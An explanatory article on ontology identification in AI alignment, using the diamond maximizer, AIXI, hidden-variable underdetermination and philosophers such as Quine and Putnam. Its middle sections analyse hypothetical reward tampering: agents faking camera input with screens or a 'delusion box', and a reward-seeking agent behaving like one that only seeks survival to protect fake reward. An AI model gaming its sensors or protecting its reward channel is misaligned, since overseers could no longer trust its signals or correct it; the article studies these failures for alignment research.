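# Ontology identification: specifying human concepts to an AI through its observations

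## What does it mean to point an AI at a thing in the world?

Ontology identification is the problem of making a goal or question given to an AI refer to the thing people mean. It is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. An AI that learns from sensors builds its own internal model of whatever produces the readings. People state goals and questions using their own concepts, like "diamond" or "chair". The AI's model may not contain those concepts, or may contain them in a form that nobody can find.

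Researchers usually explain the problem of pointing an AI at a thing in the world with the example of a machine that makes diamonds. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how one would build an agent that makes as much diamond as is physically possible. He defined the amount of diamond precisely, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Now suppose that the machine's only source of information is a camera. It receives a stream of numbers for the brightness of each pixel, and none of these numbers directly represents a carbon atom. Something has to connect the person's definition, which is in terms of atoms, to the machine's pixels.

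### Observations, latents and goals

An observation is the data a system receives through its sensors, in this case the pixel values. A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved quantity in a model that the system infers to explain its observations. Whether the stone in front of the lens is diamond or cut glass is a latent. Suppose the machine starts out giving diamond a probability of 1% and glass 99%, and that diamond produces a bright flash in 90% of frames and glass in 30%. After one flash, the probability of diamond is 0.01 × 0.9 divided by (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3), or about 3%. After five flashes in five independent frames, it is about 71%. "Diamond" exists only in the model that interprets the flashes, not in the data. A cubic zirconia that flashed just as often would make the machine equally confident that it was seeing a diamond, because its model includes only diamond and glass.

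Whether a variable is latent depends on the agent and the decision it is taking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) defines the observable variables as those the agent has immediate access to when it takes that decision, and all others as latent for that agent at that point. The paper gives Neptune as a historical example. Astronomers inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so it was a latent in their model of the solar system until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. Two parties with the same data can also differ in how well they infer a latent. In another of the paper's examples, a drone and its human operator both receive the drone's camera and laser-ranging feeds. The shapes of nearby objects are latent for both, but only the drone can interpret the laser data. Likewise, the diamond machine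 and its owner could watch the same video, and the machine might have a much better idea of whether the stone is glass.

A world model is a system's internal account of how hidden states of the world produce its observations and respond to its actions. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses a very simple kind, with a finite set of hidden states, a table for each action that gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table that gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a more general notation, in which a model M is a probability distribution P[X, Λ | M] over observations X and latents Λ, and sensor data can test only the part about X.

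The ontology of a world model is the kinds of thing it uses, meaning its latents and the relations between them. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, distinguishes this computer science sense of the word, how a particular system represents reality, from the philosophical sense, the study of what reality is like. One diamond machine might have an ontology of atoms and bonds, another might use surfaces and reflectances, and a third might use quantities that no human language has a word for. An ontology mismatch occurs when the AI's latents do not line up one to one with the concepts people use.

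A referent is the thing in the world, if there is one, that a concept or latent stands for. Diamonds exist, but Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe they are, yet the concept probably has no referent. Even when there is a referent, observations may never be enough to determine the facts about it. Wentworth notes that a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of the tree. The same is true of the atoms in a gemstone.

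The agent's goal can be written as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent that maximises it picks the actions with the highest expected number. De Blanc writes it as U: O → ℝ, a function from the states of an ontology O to the real numbers. For the diamond machine, U takes a description of the world in terms of atoms and counts the carbon atoms that have four carbon neighbours. (Yudkowsky's full version also adds up how long each atom stays in that condition.) Because U needs this type of input, nobody can evaluate it on a grid of pixels, or on the internal state of a program in which the atoms haven't been marked. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) turned this into a formal open question: given a goal in one ontology and a world model in another, how does one find the goal's ontology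 inside the world model, and which kinds of world model make this possible?

### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, the companion to the page on diamonds, Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways a hand-written definition of diamond can fail.

He calls one of them unknown substrate, meaning that we may be wrong about what diamonds consist of. The definition mentions carbon atoms, which have nuclei with six protons. Protons consist of quarks, and physicists may one day find something underneath the quarks. A programmer who knew chemistry but no nuclear physics could have written a definition that treated carbon atoms as basic, indivisible objects. A machine that later learned about nuclei would then have had a goal about objects that its best theory did not contain. Quantum field theory is less than a century old, so today's list of basic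 objects may well not be final. Still, it seems there ought to be a way to tell an AI what carbon is without first settling what lies beneath quarks.

The other failure is unknown representation. Here our physics may be perfectly correct, and the trouble is that we cannot find the diamonds inside the AI's model. It helps to start from a case where this is easy. Arbital imagines a world model that stores each atom as a small token, with the number 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms to which it is bonded. The utility function is then one line of code: count the 6s whose list contains exactly four 6s. A learned model does not arrive with such labels. Suppose that the machine has found a program that predicts the camera feed extremely well. Programmers understand the program's output, because they know what a camera signal looks like and can compare the two. Everything upstream of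 the output is opaque to them. Somewhere in it there may be a simulation of the room accurate to the atom, and they would still not know in what format, or where to read off the number of diamonds. (Arbital makes the point with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its inputs.)

Either problem can occur without the other. The token model built on outdated chemistry has a known representation but the wrong substrate. A neural network that predicts video, used by someone who knows all of physics, has the right substrate but an unknown representation. Yudkowsky expects the representation problem to arise much sooner, since a system will probably find a more efficient way to encode diamonds long before it discovers new physics. That seems right, and systems that learn their models from data have the problem from the start, because their programmers never had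 a labelled model.

### Why diamond, and why unlimited computing power?

Most things that people want from an AI are hard to define. If someone told a machine to make people flourish and it did something terrible, it would be hard to tell whether they had defined flourishing poorly or had failed to connect a good definition to the machine's model. Diamond is easy to define, so a poor definition would be an unlikely cause if a machine told to make diamond failed. Yudkowsky concludes that the difficulty of alignment cannot come only from the complexity of human values, since nobody knows how to build the diamond machine either.

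Even a precise definition can be wrong. An early version of Yudkowsky's page said that each carbon atom in diamond bonds to three others, which is true of graphite, and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether the number should be four. One reader caught the mistake and changing one word fixed it, but no one could repair a definition of flourishing that way.

Assuming unlimited computing power also simplifies the problem. A real machine would have to build compact models of the world and search them efficiently for good plans, which Arbital says could be identified with the entire problem of building a general AI. With enough computing power, one can write down a brute-force procedure instead. In Yudkowsky's basic version of the problem, the computer still sits inside the world that it changes, so the agent must understand that an anvil dropped on its hardware would end its work, and must make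 sure that any agents it builds share its goal. It may meet other agents that can predict its choices. It also faces logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from what it already knows. So he adds a simpler "unreflective" version, in which the computer sits outside the world, connected to it only by an input and an output channel, and no other agent predicts what it will do. He thinks the remaining problem is plausibly just ontology identification.

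Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, commented under the diamond page that he doubted the simplified problem was much easier than the real one. A commenter on the companion page called ontology identification an artefact of the toy example. The commenter argued that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and mark the diamonds in it, which everyone agrees is a dead end for real goals. On this view, a system that learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same mechanism to work out what the word means after its model of physics changed. The commenter reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently given the same response.

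The objection succeeds against hand-written definitions but is weaker against the general problem, and the commenter granted that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is difficult. A system that learns the word "diamond" from its perceptions still has to settle whether the word refers to the stone, the light from the stone, or whatever people tend to call a diamond. Learning moves the difficulty from the programmer's definition to the training process, where it may be harder to see.

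### History

De Blanc's paper came out of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He considered an agent that has a goal about the movement of atoms and then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer basic. He called this an ontological crisis, and Pärnpuu credits him with the first definition of the problem. Soares and Fallenstein put ontology identification on MIRI's list of open technical problems, and Yudkowsky developed it through the diamond example in his Arbital pages, which Pärnpuu was citing by 2016. Wentworth's "pointers problem" of 2020 starts from the human side. It is the problem of finding what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the latents in a person's head. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to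 get an AI to reveal things it knows that its cameras do not show. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and noted the close relation to ontology identification. The formal work is recent. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats translation between ontologies as a linear map that must preserve certain structure. Wentworth and Lorell proved conditions under which one agent's latents are guaranteed to be a function of another's. Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce honest answers, even if all the feedback is correct.

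### Having the concept, locating it, tying a goal to it

These authors were not all working on the same problem. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) responded to readers who had used Wentworth's name for the problem to cover several related issues without distinguishing them. The diamond machine involves three distinct tasks: the AI has to have the concept, people may need to locate it in the AI, and the AI's goal or answers have to depend on it.

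An AI has the concept of diamond if its world model represents diamonds in a way that lets it distinguish them from glass and predict how they behave. There are decent grounds for optimism that an AI will learn such concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could not do without already having most of the concepts those words might refer to. They add that neural networks appear to contain many representations that people can interpret, and that researchers can often graft together parts of separately trained networks. They infer that different minds converge on similar concepts to a large extent, though they say that nobody had a mathematical guarantee of this when they wrote.

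People have to locate the concept in the AI's model. The program with the atom-by-atom simulation somewhere inside it contains everything one could want to know about diamonds, but its programmers can't find any of it. Even if they do find the concept, a system that keeps learning may reorganise its model and leave their label attached to the wrong part.

The machine's owner needs its goal to be tied to its concept of diamond. Suppose that the machine has an excellent concept of diamond and that engineers have found it, but the training signal rewards bright flashes on the camera. The machine can tell glass from diamond, but it has no reason to prefer diamond. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe the general form of this problem. Engineers train a model to predict what the cameras will show, and a planner picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Some of those actions tamper with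 the cameras. The model may well represent the tampering, but the planner ranks actions only by their predicted footage.

Tying an AI's goal to a concept does not strictly require locating that concept inside the AI. Parents teach children the word "dog" without seeing inside their heads, and it mostly works. Training might likewise tie an AI's goal to the right concept, but this would be hard to check without locating the concept. People often reply that a modern language model obviously understands what a diamond is, but this addresses only whether the AI has the concept, not whether anyone can locate it or tie the AI's goal to it.

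The obstacle to pointing an AI at a thing in the world is that, in the formal setting of Friedl and colleagues, the training signal can depend only on variables that the developers observe. The number of properly bonded carbon atoms is not one of these variables. If the developers have only the camera to go by, every reward and correction they give is a response to what the camera showed.

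## Why not define the goal as the right sensor readings?

If developers can observe diamonds only through a camera, they could define the goal in terms of the camera's signal rather than the diamonds. They know the signal's format, so they can write a function that scores each frame by how much it looks like a diamond, without searching a world model. But tampering with the camera can also produce such a frame, as with the planner that Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe.

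The problem is easiest to see with AIXI, the idealised agent in Arbital's discussion of diamonds. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so if it does the wrong thing, poor planning is not the cause.

### How AIXI chooses an action

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) built AIXI from two older theories. Decision theory covers how to act when you know the probability of each outcome. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction covers how to predict a sequence without knowing what produces it.

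In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward from its environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, where the reward could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

To choose an action, AIXI considers every computer program that takes a sequence of actions as input and outputs a sequence of observations and rewards. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment. AIXI discards the programs whose output differs from what it has received so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Then, for each available action, it calculates the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime if it keeps choosing well, and takes the action with the highest total.

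Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 20 bits long and the other 23. The shorter one has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, the expected reward is about 0.89. Looking one step ahead, AIXI would pull the lever rather than take a certain reward of 0.8. If the lever then gave no reward, AIXI would drop the shorter program and rely on the longer one.

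AIXI picks the action a_k that maximises Σ … max Σ [r_k + … + r_m] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), where r_k to r_m are the rewards from the current step k to the final step m, and the last sum runs over the programs q that fit the observations and rewards. The sums and maxima alternate because AIXI averages over its possible next observations, then chooses another action.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although others may do better in a particular environment. The guarantee also depends on the choice of weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent may never act well because it strongly believes that departing from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever.

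Nobody can run AIXI because it is only limit-computable, meaning a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, with no way to tell when that has happened. Hutter's cut-down version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs of up to l bits that run in time t, and needs computing time of about t × 2^l. For 100-bit programs, 2^l is about 10^30.

### The screen beats the diamond

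Suppose we replace AIXI's reward with a score of 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. The machine can try to make a diamond, which yields the desired picture with probability 0.6 because the process sometimes fails. Or it can put a screen in front of the camera and display a photograph of a diamond, which yields the picture with probability 0.99. The screen has the higher expected score, so the machine uses it. Improving the manufacturing process until it works 98% of the time would not change the decision.

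Adding sensors can help for a while. Suppose that the goal requires the right readings from a camera, a scale and a hardness tester, that an honest attempt to make a diamond still satisfies all three with probability 0.6, and that the machine can fool each sensor independently with probability 0.8. Faking all three then works with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, so making a diamond is the better choice. But if the machine learns to fool each sensor with probability 0.9, faking all three works with probability 0.73 and becomes the better choice again. The machine might also find that all three signals pass through one cable, where it could fake them together. Adding sensors works only while the machine is bad at faking, so it is not a reliable defence against a very capable one.

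Arbital describes a more elaborate version, in which AIXI builds a separate machine that takes control of AIXI's webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. The argument applies to any score that depends only on the webcam's output.

### Ring and Orseau's delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) includes this possibility in a formal model. The model splits the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a "delusion box" between that world and the agent's inputs. The box is a function d: O → O that turns the observation the world produces into the one the agent receives. The agent writes the program for d as part of each action. Initially, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

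Ring and Orseau compared agents that were all variations on AIXI and differed in what they maximised and how they weighted the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises its reward, which arrives as part of its observation, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do so at the latest once it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects without using the box. If r̄ is 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. The actual threshold could be lower, because the calculation assumes that the agent would earn the full reward in any world without a box. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the necessary confidence.

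The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations satisfy some goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If three observations are enough to satisfy the goal and satisfying it without the box would take ten steps, the agent will use the box once it gives the box a probability above 2^(3−10), which is less than 1%.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It would make errors predicting the real world, which is complicated, so it has the box output something predictable.

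Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more hypotheses, and it learns nothing about the world from a signal it wrote itself. But this doesn't help anyone who wants diamonds, because the agent values information whatever it is about.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" and do not claim full proofs. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

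Hutter thought that AIXI probably would not hack its reward system, which he compared to taking drugs, because it would die and so collect little reward in the long run. He referred readers to Ring and Orseau for the other view, and their paper contains a fairly good answer to his argument. Their reinforcement-learning agent replaces only the reward part of its input, so it can still see and reason. When they also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, they found that in a simple case the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive. The risk of death therefore gives the agent a reason to protect its supply of fake reward rather than give it up.

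A better reason to doubt that an agent would fake its observations is that it needs them to plan. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that this weakens the incentive when the agent and its reward function share a camera. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fake that camera's input and keep its own view clear.

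### Computing utility on the hidden state

People don't usually judge whether things are going well by their current sensations alone. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) uses his dogs as an example. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the state of the dogs in his mental model, and he had a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong.

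He proposed that an agent should compute its utility in two steps. It first finds the model q0 that best explains its history h of actions and observations, which is the program q that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q), where ρ(q) is the program's prior probability. Then it computes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q0) × u_q0(h, z)

where the sum runs over z, the possible histories of the model's internal states. In words, the agent works out how probable each hidden course of events is, given everything it has done and seen, and averages the utility over them.

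In the screen example, suppose the machine succeeds in making a diamond 60% of the time and the utility is 1 if a diamond exists. Trying to make one then has an expected utility of 0.6. If there was no diamond to begin with, putting up the screen has an expected utility of 0, however good the picture, because the history includes the machine's action of putting up the screen. This is why Hibbard insists that the utility must depend on actions as well as observations.

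Hibbard tested the idea on two toy worlds made of true-or-false variables. In one, the agent directly observes a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores a point whenever its last action matched the variable. It can also overwrite what it sees, which serves as a delusion box. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. With the box switched on permanently, it averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove the result for agents in general. Both examples also reward the agent directly for knowing something, which a diamond goal does not. He notes that in a fully deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to watch.

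*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* gives an example closer to the diamond machine. An agent on a grid gets a reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain tile. Everitt and colleagues compare this to taping little pictures to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

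A reward function with access to the agent's whole history could prevent this, for instance by giving reward only if the agent took one step up, walked right and stopped. But anyone who could write that function could program the route directly. Everitt and colleagues also examine Hibbard's alternative of giving the reward function the agent's belief state, the summary of its history that it uses to predict what it will see next. This can work in the grid world because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later, so it predicts better if it tracks where the real diamonds are. Everitt and colleagues leave open which kind of reward function would be easier to design, and suggest that the best ones may use both the history and the beliefs.

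*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly concludes that an agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself. Such an agent can still fail if its model of the world is wrong. In an example from *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

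### Finding the diamonds in the program

Hibbard's formula contains the term u_q0(h, z), which assigns a utility to the internal states of the model. Someone has to define this term before the agent has learned the model. This is easy in chess, where programmers can write the whole model themselves, but impossible if they know nothing about the environment. For the physical world, Hibbard proposes that programmers write a specification, using words, pictures or anything else that might help, and that the agent match it to some structure in the model it learns. In one of his toy worlds, the specification picks out the only variable that the agent does not observe.

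He assumes that the agent has an algorithm for the matching and does not explain how it would work in general. For the diamond machine, that algorithm would solve ontology identification. The repair therefore removes the incentive to fake the picture only if someone has already identified which part of the model represents the diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues attach the same condition to rewards based on the agent's beliefs. They imagine two predictive models that both assign 90% probability to the world being in state 1 and 10% to state 2. One stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if used with the second. If the reward function decodes some beliefs incorrectly, the agent may be able to score well by coming to hold them, which is a new form of the faking the proposal was meant to prevent.

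Interpreting AIXI's hypotheses is a much harder problem than avoiding reading two numbers in the wrong order. Hibbard's toy models have a few variables with one-line rules, and his agent settles on a single model. AIXI keeps every program that fits its observations, and those programs can have any internal structure. Hutter remarks that any ontology AIXI has is "implicit in these programs". A utility function for diamonds would have to identify them in each program separately, and Arbital points out that no general rule translates an arbitrary program that predicts a webcam's input into a statement about carbon atoms.

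This remains a problem in more recent versions of AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function, partly because a goal that users can specify might be useful for alignment. The function still takes the history of actions and observations as its input. That may be enough in principle, since Hibbard's u(h) is also a function of the history. But writing such a function for diamonds would require knowing how much diamond each history implies, and that information is inside the programs.

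Some of the programs could be very strange. Arbital gives the example of a program that predicts the webcam's output by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves, then getting that civilisation to forecast the next bits. To extract the amount of diamond in front of the camera, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and find whatever concept it has that resembles diamond. Even then, this would work only if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond there was outside the simulation. Yudkowsky concludes that we may have to accept as explanations only programs written in a form that people know how to search.

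## Why do many hidden models fit the same observations?

Many models predict exactly the same observations and differ only in their latents. Data can only rule out a model whose predictions differ from those of other models, so more data would not narrow AIXI's many programs down to the one true model.

### Two sensors and three models

Suppose a closed box sometimes contains an object. Once a minute, two sensors each report 1 for "object" or 0 for "no object". Over a long period, both report 1 in 40% of readings and both report 0 in another 40%. In 10% only the first reports 1, and in the last 10% only the second does. The sensors agree 80% of the time, while two fair coins would agree only 50% of the time, so it makes sense to look for a hidden variable that explains the agreement. Here are three models that fit these frequencies perfectly.

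In model A, a hidden bit equals 1 half the time, and each sensor independently copies it correctly with probability q. Both sensors report 1 if the bit is 1 and both copy it correctly, or if the bit is 0 and both copy it incorrectly. The probability of this is ½q² + ½(1 − q)², which equals 0.4 when q is about 0.887.

In model B, the latent variable is the first sensor's reading. It equals 1 with probability 0.5, and the second sensor matches it with probability 0.8, so both sensors read 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

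In model C, the hidden state is "both 1" with probability 0.3, "both 0" with probability 0.3, and "unrelated" with probability 0.4. In the unrelated state, each sensor independently reports 0 or 1 with equal probability. Overall, both sensors report 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

All three models also give the right frequencies for the other combinations. Each has an obvious candidate for the state that means "object present", and the probability of that state depends heavily on the model:

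| Model | State that means "object present" | Probability if both sensors report 1 | Probability if only the first reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The hidden bit is 1 | 0.984 | 0.5 |
| B | The first sensor reports 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | "Both 1" | 0.75 | 0 |

When the sensors disagree, the three models' answers differ about as much as they could. More readings of this kind can't distinguish the models, because all three assign the same probability to every possible sequence of readings. If a learner initially considers A twice as probable as B, that ratio will be the same after a million readings.

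Infinitely many other models fit. Even if the latent has only two states, a model has five adjustable numbers: how often the state is 1, and how often each sensor reports 1 in each state. The four observed frequencies must add up to 1, so they give only three constraints.

A model like B is always available. Wentworth and Lorell use this fact in a proof. If one observable is taken as the latent, it and a second observable are independent given that latent, because someone who already knows the first reading learns nothing more by looking at it again. Their natural latents must also satisfy a further condition, which rules this out. A learner that only has to explain why its sensors agree may therefore settle on a sensor reading as its concept of the object, the same mistake as a machine that accepts a photograph of a diamond in place of the diamond.

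Opening the box, or using a magnet to hold the first sensor at 1, would provide a different kind of data that could help tell the models apart. If B is a causal account, in which the second sensor copies the first, the second should now report 1 in 80% of readings. Under A and C it should still report 1 half the time, so the magnet could rule out B but could not distinguish A from C. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general situation, in which two representations are equivalent on observations but differ on the effects of interventions.

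### Rotated and mixed sources

The same problem occurs with sensors that return continuous numbers. Suppose that the readings depend on two hidden quantities, the amount of diamond on a bench, s₁, and the brightness of the lamp above it, s₂. Measure each from its average, scale it to have a variance of 1, and suppose that the two are independent and follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Now define two new quantities:

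u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

These are also Gaussian with a variance of 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so, being jointly Gaussian, they are independent. A learner can therefore explain the readings just as well with u and v as with s₁ and s₂, by adjusting its model of how each sensor responds. Any other rotation of the pair works too, because the probability of a pair of values depends only on s₁² + s₂², which rotation leaves unchanged. If the owner mistook u for the amount of diamond and told the machine to increase it, the machine could do so just by turning up the lamp.

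The rotation trick depends on the sources being Gaussian. If they are not, and the sensors add them together in different proportions, we can usually recover them. But real sensors rarely just add their sources together. A camera image, for example, depends on shapes, positions and lighting in a very nonlinear way.

In *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999), Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that in the nonlinear case one can always construct independent latents from the observations, and that there are many ways to do so. For example, if the observations are height and weight, the first latent can be a person's percentile for height, and the second their percentile for weight among people of exactly that height. The two are independent, since knowing someone's height doesn't help predict whether they are heavy for their height. Together they determine the person's height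 and weight. One could equally start with weight and then take height among people of that weight, which gives a different pair. In both cases the first latent is only a rescaled observation, much as in model B.

Many researchers still hoped that networks trained on unlabelled images would learn "disentangled" latents, such as one for an object's shape and another for its position. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that images alone cannot guarantee this. Any set of two or more independent latents can be transformed in infinitely many ways so that every new latent depends on every old one, while their joint distribution stays the same. One way is to convert each latent to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. The transformed latents can generate exactly the same images.

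The same paper describes an experiment with more than 12,000 trained networks, covering six methods and seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled networks without labels. A given network may still learn disentangled latents, because every learning method favors some solutions over others. The theorem implies that when the latents come out right, this bias is the reason. Later work has largely studied which added assumptions make the latents identifiable.

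### Does a preference for short programs help?

A learner that prefers short descriptions, as AIXI does, has a strong reason to infer some hidden cause. Suppose twenty sensors monitor the same box. A model like A needs 21 numbers, one for how often the object is there and one for the reliability of each sensor. A table with the probability of every combination of readings, and no latent variable, needs 2²⁰ − 1 numbers, more than a million.

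It has much less reason to choose the right one. With two sensors, B is probably the shortest of the three models, since it needs only the numbers 0.5 and 0.8, while A needs 0.5 and (1 + √0.6)/2. In the lamp example, a description in terms of u and v has as many numbers as one in terms of s₁ and s₂, so the original latents are shorter only if the sensors happen to respond to them in an especially simple way.

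The length of a program also depends on the programming language. A standard theorem limits this effect. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a given output differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. For prediction, the constant stops mattering once there is enough data, because worse predictors fall further behind as observations accumulate. But if two models predict equally well, more data never reduces the constant's effect on their relative probability. Suppose A is 10 bits shorter than C in one language and 10 bits longer in another. Then A is 1,024 times as probable as C for a learner that uses the first language and 1/1,024 as probable for a learner that uses the second, however much data they share.

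### Goodman's emeralds and Quine's rabbits

Philosophers noticed the dependence on language before computer scientists did. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", so it can't by itself explain why we expect emeralds first examined after t to be green.

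Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, with a definition that mentions a time, only because we start with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", with blue before t and green after. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a time. Goodman's solution was that people should extend the words they have successfully extended before, which he called entrenched. This is a reasonable description of what people do, but it offers little help with an AI that builds its latents from scratch and has no such history with our words.

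Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe a machine learning version of the puzzle. A network has learned the function |x|, the size of a number regardless of its sign, from examples between −1 and 1, but a triangle wave that repeats forever fits those examples equally well. They comment that the better choice may be "latent in an experimenter's intent", in which case studying the examples could not reveal it. In this case and Goodman's, a further observation would separate the rivals, such as an example at x = 3 or an emerald examined after t. The case of the two sensors is harder because no further reading from the box would separate A, B and C.

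Willard Van Orman Quine's example in *Word and Object* (1960) is closer to the two sensors. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but must first translate the word for "same". Each of the three meanings can be kept by translating that word to suit it. Quine concluded that there was no fact about which meaning was correct.

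The choice among the three translations hardly matters if people only want to talk about rabbits, because all three apply on the same occasions. It matters a great deal if a machine is to maximise gavagai. A machine that counts rabbit stages would value one rabbit that lives for ten years the same as ten rabbits that live for one year each. A machine that counts rabbit parts might breed very large rabbits.

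Gareth Evans replied to Quine in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that the way words combine is further evidence of what they mean. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, speakers should agree to "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot, because a white part is there. If they refuse, "rabbit" is the simpler reading. A follower of Quine could reinterpret "white" as well, but each such change makes the translation more complicated. Children seem to avoid the problem by assuming that a new word names a whole object. This works because the adults who teach them make the same assumption, which an AI may not share.

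Quine made a similar claim about science, that rival theories could agree on every possible observation. Wentworth and Lorell credit him with popularising the problem of indeterminacy that their theorems address. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991) that new instruments change what counts as a possible observation, so theories that agree on every possible observation today may not do so later. This is a good reason for optimism about science, but it applies less to a machine with fixed sensors, at least until somebody gives it a new sensor or lets it experiment.

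### Putnam's permutations and Lewis's natural properties

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argued that even a complete list of true sentences would not fix what the words refer to. For example, in a world with two stones, of which only the left one is a diamond, the sentence "the left stone is a diamond" is true. It remains true if "the left stone" is reinterpreted to refer to the right stone and "diamond" to apply only to the right stone. If every name, property and relation is reinterpreted in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. Putnam's own example reinterprets "a cat is on a mat" as a sentence about cherries and trees.

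Most people respond that "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence to the list of sentences to interpret, and that one can reinterpret "cause" like any other word. David Lewis rejected this reply in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), pointing out that the proposal requires the causal connection to exist, not just a sentence about causes to be true under some interpretation.

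Lewis seems right about this, and the permutation argument is a less serious problem for the diamond machine than the two sensors are. Reinterpreting the machine's internal symbols doesn't change what it does, so if it produces diamonds, its owner still gets diamonds. Models A, B and C, however, can lead to different actions.

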